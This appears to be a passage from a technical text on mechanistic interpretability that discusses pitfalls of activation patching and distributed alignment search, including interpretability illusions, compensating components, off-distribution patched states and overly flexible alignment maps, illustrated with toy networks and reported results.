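Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the name, arguing that such a patch reveals a fact about the network and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the remainder still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to h₃ in the small network, which everyone agrees is the right direction. The remainder of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The right direction therefore loses 80 per cent of its effect and looks illusory.

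This figure depends on Wu and colleagues' choice to patch along the remainder without scaling it back to length 1. The remainder has a length of only 0.45. They state that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result.

| Direction | Y from the whole direction | Y from the remainder, not rescaled | Y from the remainder, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
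| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both remainders point along (0,2,1), the only combination the output depends on, so patching along it always transfers the source run's output. The test therefore can't distinguish the right direction from the suspect one in this network, with or without rescaling. That supports Wu and colleagues' broader point about the example, though not their specific number. This limitation matters less for GPT-2's MLP, because it has 768 outputs and different directions can leave different remainders.

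The deeper disagreement is over how to describe the network. Let s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. The output is then

Y = s − d + h₃

and all three terms equal x on ordinary runs, so Y = x − x + x. In this description nothing is dormant. The network copies x three times, and two of the copies cancel, much like the paths in the cancelling network. Patching the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes s and leaves d alone, so it gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

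Both descriptions give the same output for every possible h, so no experiment on this network can choose between them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but prefer the first description for real models because they think nearly perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common, because the directions appear even with random weights, and because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. The MLP in layer 8 has almost no role in the task if we accept heads and MLPs as the natural units, but it contains two strong effects that cancel if any direction can be a unit.

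Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. Lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of its lead without changing the answer, so they regard switching 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find the signal. But the right name was typically 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and removing 46.7 per cent of that lead on a log scale still leaves it 6 to 7 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that three components with an effect of this size could together switch the answer.

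The objection to Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts is stronger. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues expect many directions to pass such a test, because patching along the direction only has to produce the answer it was trained to produce.

### Parts that do more than the whole

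Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe a way to check this in *Whose Effect Is It?* When we split an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the changes in the output add up to roughly the change from patching the whole activation, as long as the output responds roughly linearly. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts change the output in the opposite direction.

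In the small network, moving from x = 1 to x = 5 changes the output Y by +4 through s, −4 through d and +4 through h₃, for a total of +4. Patching s and h₃ together while holding d fixed changes Y by +8. The single direction with the largest effect is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching it gives Y = 9.3, although replacing the entire input gives only Y = 5. An experimenter who chose the direction with the largest effect would therefore choose one that mixes all three numbers.

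DAS often has this preference, because its usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the target answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on the state at the last position after the final layer. That site is a full cut, so patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching along a DAS direction for the sentiment of film reviews moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the input did. Across six small models, the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the patch came close to that effect across fourteen models.

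Inside the network, DAS trained with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most sites, including some where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of this extra effect came through attention. The comparison takes little compute, because patching the whole activation requires no training.

In GPT-2 small, patching the learned MLP direction has an effect of 46.7 per cent, compared with −8 per cent for patching the whole MLP. Patching the residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also has a larger effect than patching its whole site, at 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6. But most of that effect remains when the whole site is patched, whereas almost none of the MLP direction's effect does.

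### Two paths that each suffice

A patch can also miss an effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which A and B both copy an input bit X, and the output is

Y = A or B

On ordinary runs Y equals X. If X is 1 and we put 0 into A, B still holds 1 and Y stays 1. The same happens if we put 0 into B. If we tested the two sites one at a time, we would conclude that neither matters, although putting 0 into both changes Y.

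Putting 1 into A on a run with X = 0 does change Y, so the effect is missing in only one direction, as with the "or" circuit in the discussion of noising and denoising. Unlike in that circuit, the two components here hold copies of the same bit, so their values never differ on ordinary runs.

The example also shows why a search for the responsible components can have several correct answers. A common test sets every component outside a proposed circuit to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A,B} all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit eliminates {A,B}, but {A} and {B} are symmetric, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

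Adding interventions resolves the tie. When X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1. A model of the network that contains only B wrongly predicts 0, and a model that contains only A fails when we set B to 1 instead. Only the model that contains both A and B predicts every result. We could choose these interventions because we knew the wiring. In a language model, a second path may work only on some texts, and researchers don't know in advance which patches would reveal it.

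### Compensation in trained models

Trained models contain components that make up for others. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues call the heads that take over from the copying heads *backup* heads. Makelov and colleagues found that a direction computed only from what the three main copying heads read removed 111.5 per cent of the right name's lead, while the direction that DAS found at the same site removed 140.7 per cent. They conjecture that the DAS direction removed more because it also affects heads in later layers outside the main circuit, and they note that the backup heads behave similarly. DAS selects for large effects, which could also explain part of the gap.

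*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, a technique that would give a network an obvious reason to learn backups. Disabling one layer usually affected only a few later layers. The study also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token on ordinary runs.

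That last finding suggests how compensation could arise without a backup that activates only when another component fails. Suppose one component adds c to the right answer's score and a later component always subtracts 0.6c, whatever the value of c. The 0.6 is invented, but the arithmetic is general.

| Contribution of the component | Response of the later component | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (ordinary run) | −3 | 2 |
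| 2 (average value) | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 0 |

Removing the component takes away 5 points, but the total falls by only 2. Something seems to have repaired the other 3, although the later component has followed the same rule throughout. The apparent repair is 3 points for zero ablation but 1.8 for mean ablation, so its size depends on what we put in place of the activation.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes this claim about compensation in general. It describes compensation as a fixed coefficient that is always present, and treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of the same change. On this account, an ablation only reveals compensation that was already there. Earlier researchers had found compensating components by ablating first and then seeing what changed, and the most systematic of their studies concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely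 to have a single mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* adds that all the compensators found so far are in late layers because the usual measurement gets less reliable further from the output, so others may exist in earlier layers.

In the invented example, an ordinary patch correctly shows that the output changes by 2. It would be a mistake to conclude that the component contributes only 2, or, if the later component cancelled the change completely, that all donors at the site are interchangeable. Path patching can hold the later component at its ordinary value, which would give the full change of 5. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects, and researchers need to state which one they measured.

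### States that no input produces

Even an ordinary patch of a whole activation puts the donor activation in a context where it may never normally occur. This gives patching information that ordinary runs lack, but the network may respond in a way that training never shaped.

Suppose we change the sum network so that the output is

Y = 2u + v + 10 · (v at A − v at B)²

The two copies of v are always equal on ordinary runs, so the last term is 0 and the network behaves exactly like the original. But if we patch an activation from a run with v = 1 into a run with v = 0, the term adds 10.

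| Donor (u,v) at A | Y if B holds 0 | Y if B holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 11 |
| (0,1) | 10 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 13 |
| (1,1) | 12 | 3 |

All four rows differ, so there are four causal classes instead of two. The partition is correct by definition, but the copy of v at A makes a difference only when it differs from the value at B, which never happens on ordinary runs. We could avoid the problem by patching only from donors that have the same v as the context. But then we could never put (0,0) and (0,1) into the same context, so we could not learn from patching whether the copy of v matters.

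*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that several common interventions often push activations away from their natural distribution. It distinguishes *harmless* divergence, which does not affect the later layers, from *pernicious* divergence, which activates a hidden pathway and produces the expected behaviour through the wrong mechanism.

The distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural one does not show whether the patch is misleading. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, every natural state has the form (x, 0, x). The harmless state (5,0,1), in which only the disconnected number has changed, and the state (1,0,5), which results from patching the number that the network uses, are both 2.83 away from the nearest natural state. The misleading state (3,2,1), which relies on the dormant number, is only 2.45 away, so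 a rule that discarded the most distant patches would keep it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same problem in language models. To know which patches worked by the wrong route, they built the routes themselves by adding hidden units to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each unit responds only when activity in a later layer goes beyond anything the test prompts produce, so the units are inactive on those prompts. They could switch the units off after each patch and check whether the answer changed.

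On a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", successful patches were scored by their distance from the nearest natural activation. This score identified the patches that relied on a hidden route with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. If anything, these misleading patches were closer to natural activations than the others.

Their alternative repeats the patched run but keeps every later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. When individual neurons left their natural range, this method reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. This is partly by design, since some of the planted routes consist of exactly what the method switches off. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.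 First mapping the later activity onto nearby natural activations raised the AUROC in some cases, but no version was reliable.

Liu and Chen also tested how readily DAS uses such routes. When they trained it on models with planted units of the detectable kinds, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those units. In GPT-2 small, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions that actually carry the property, it still found false successes despite the penalty.

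Planted routes show that the method can fail, but they don't show how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The figure was about 30 per cent in one setting with unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, where a restricted form of DAS had to change whether a verb was singular or plural without using the main directions at the site. The test misses unnatural combinations of ordinary values, so interventions may rely on unnatural activations more often than these figures show.

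Researchers also check directly how close patched activations are to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the patched activations in its experiments on Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length. But most pairs of ordinary activations at the same positions already had a cosine similarity between 0.997 and 1, so a high value is a weak test. A better argument is that the study's interventions moved activations by similar amounts at different positions but changed the behaviour at only one of them. General disruption can't explain that result, though a hidden pathway at that one position still could.

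### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate an activation before it swaps coordinates. A more flexible method could use any invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, for any network and any algorithm, some invertible function aligns the two perfectly. One condition is that different inputs give different activations in every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues proved something close to this for the last token.

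For example, suppose the later layers receive a pair of bits (u,v) and output 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Someone proposes that the network first computes o = "u or v" and n = "u and v", then outputs 1 if o is 1 and n is 0. The network computes neither o nor n, but a map can assign values of both to its activations.

| Activation | o | n | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
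| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2,2), which no input produces | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To swap o from a run on (0,0) into a run on (1,1), we look up the base activation, change o from 1 to 0, and find an activation with o = 0 and n = 1, which is (2,2). The network outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 per cent. The map alone computes "or" and "and".

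Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on networks with random weights and reached nearly perfect IIA on both the equal-pairs task that Geiger and colleagues had used for DAS and the names task. They note that their proof describes something like overfitting, yet their trained maps also worked on inputs not used in training. Wu and colleagues' advice to train on many examples and test on others is therefore not enough when the map is this flexible.

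One response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this may be advisable when there is reason to believe the network stores the property linearly. Otherwise, researchers would have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity case by case. Restricting the map doesn't remove the problem entirely. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' remark that even a linear map sometimes reaches a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy.

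*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a control that works with any type of map, which is to apply the same method to the trained network and to copies with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to human emotions. If k of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to reach 0.048 if none of them matches the trained network. The paper tried this on linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but the result didn't differ significantly from 100 randomised networks at any layer.

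The random-network control serves the same purpose for alignment maps as Hewitt and Liang's random labels do for probes. It can show that a score isn't evidence of learning, but a trained network that beats random ones could still fit several incompatible algorithms. Patching a whole activation avoids this problem because it uses no trained map, but it can't show how the activation stores information.

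### Classes relative to the patches tried

If we group donors by their whole rows in the patch table, adding another context can split a class but never merge two, because donors that already differ in some context will still differ. The partition from a smaller table is therefore either the same as the one we get after adding contexts or coarser. In the example with "or", both donors are in one class when the table has only runs on X = 1, and adding runs on X = 0 separates them.

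But we can't get a partition that describes ordinary runs just by adding more and more contexts. Contexts that no input produces can separate donors that the network never treats differently on its own, as happens in the modified sum network. The partition can also change with what we replace. In Makelov and colleagues' network, the pair (h₁,h₂) has one class when we patch both numbers and many when we patch one direction.

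A causal partition therefore always depends on which part of the activation we replaced, which donors and contexts we tried, and what we held fixed downstream. The claim that two activations have the same effect is incomplete without these details.
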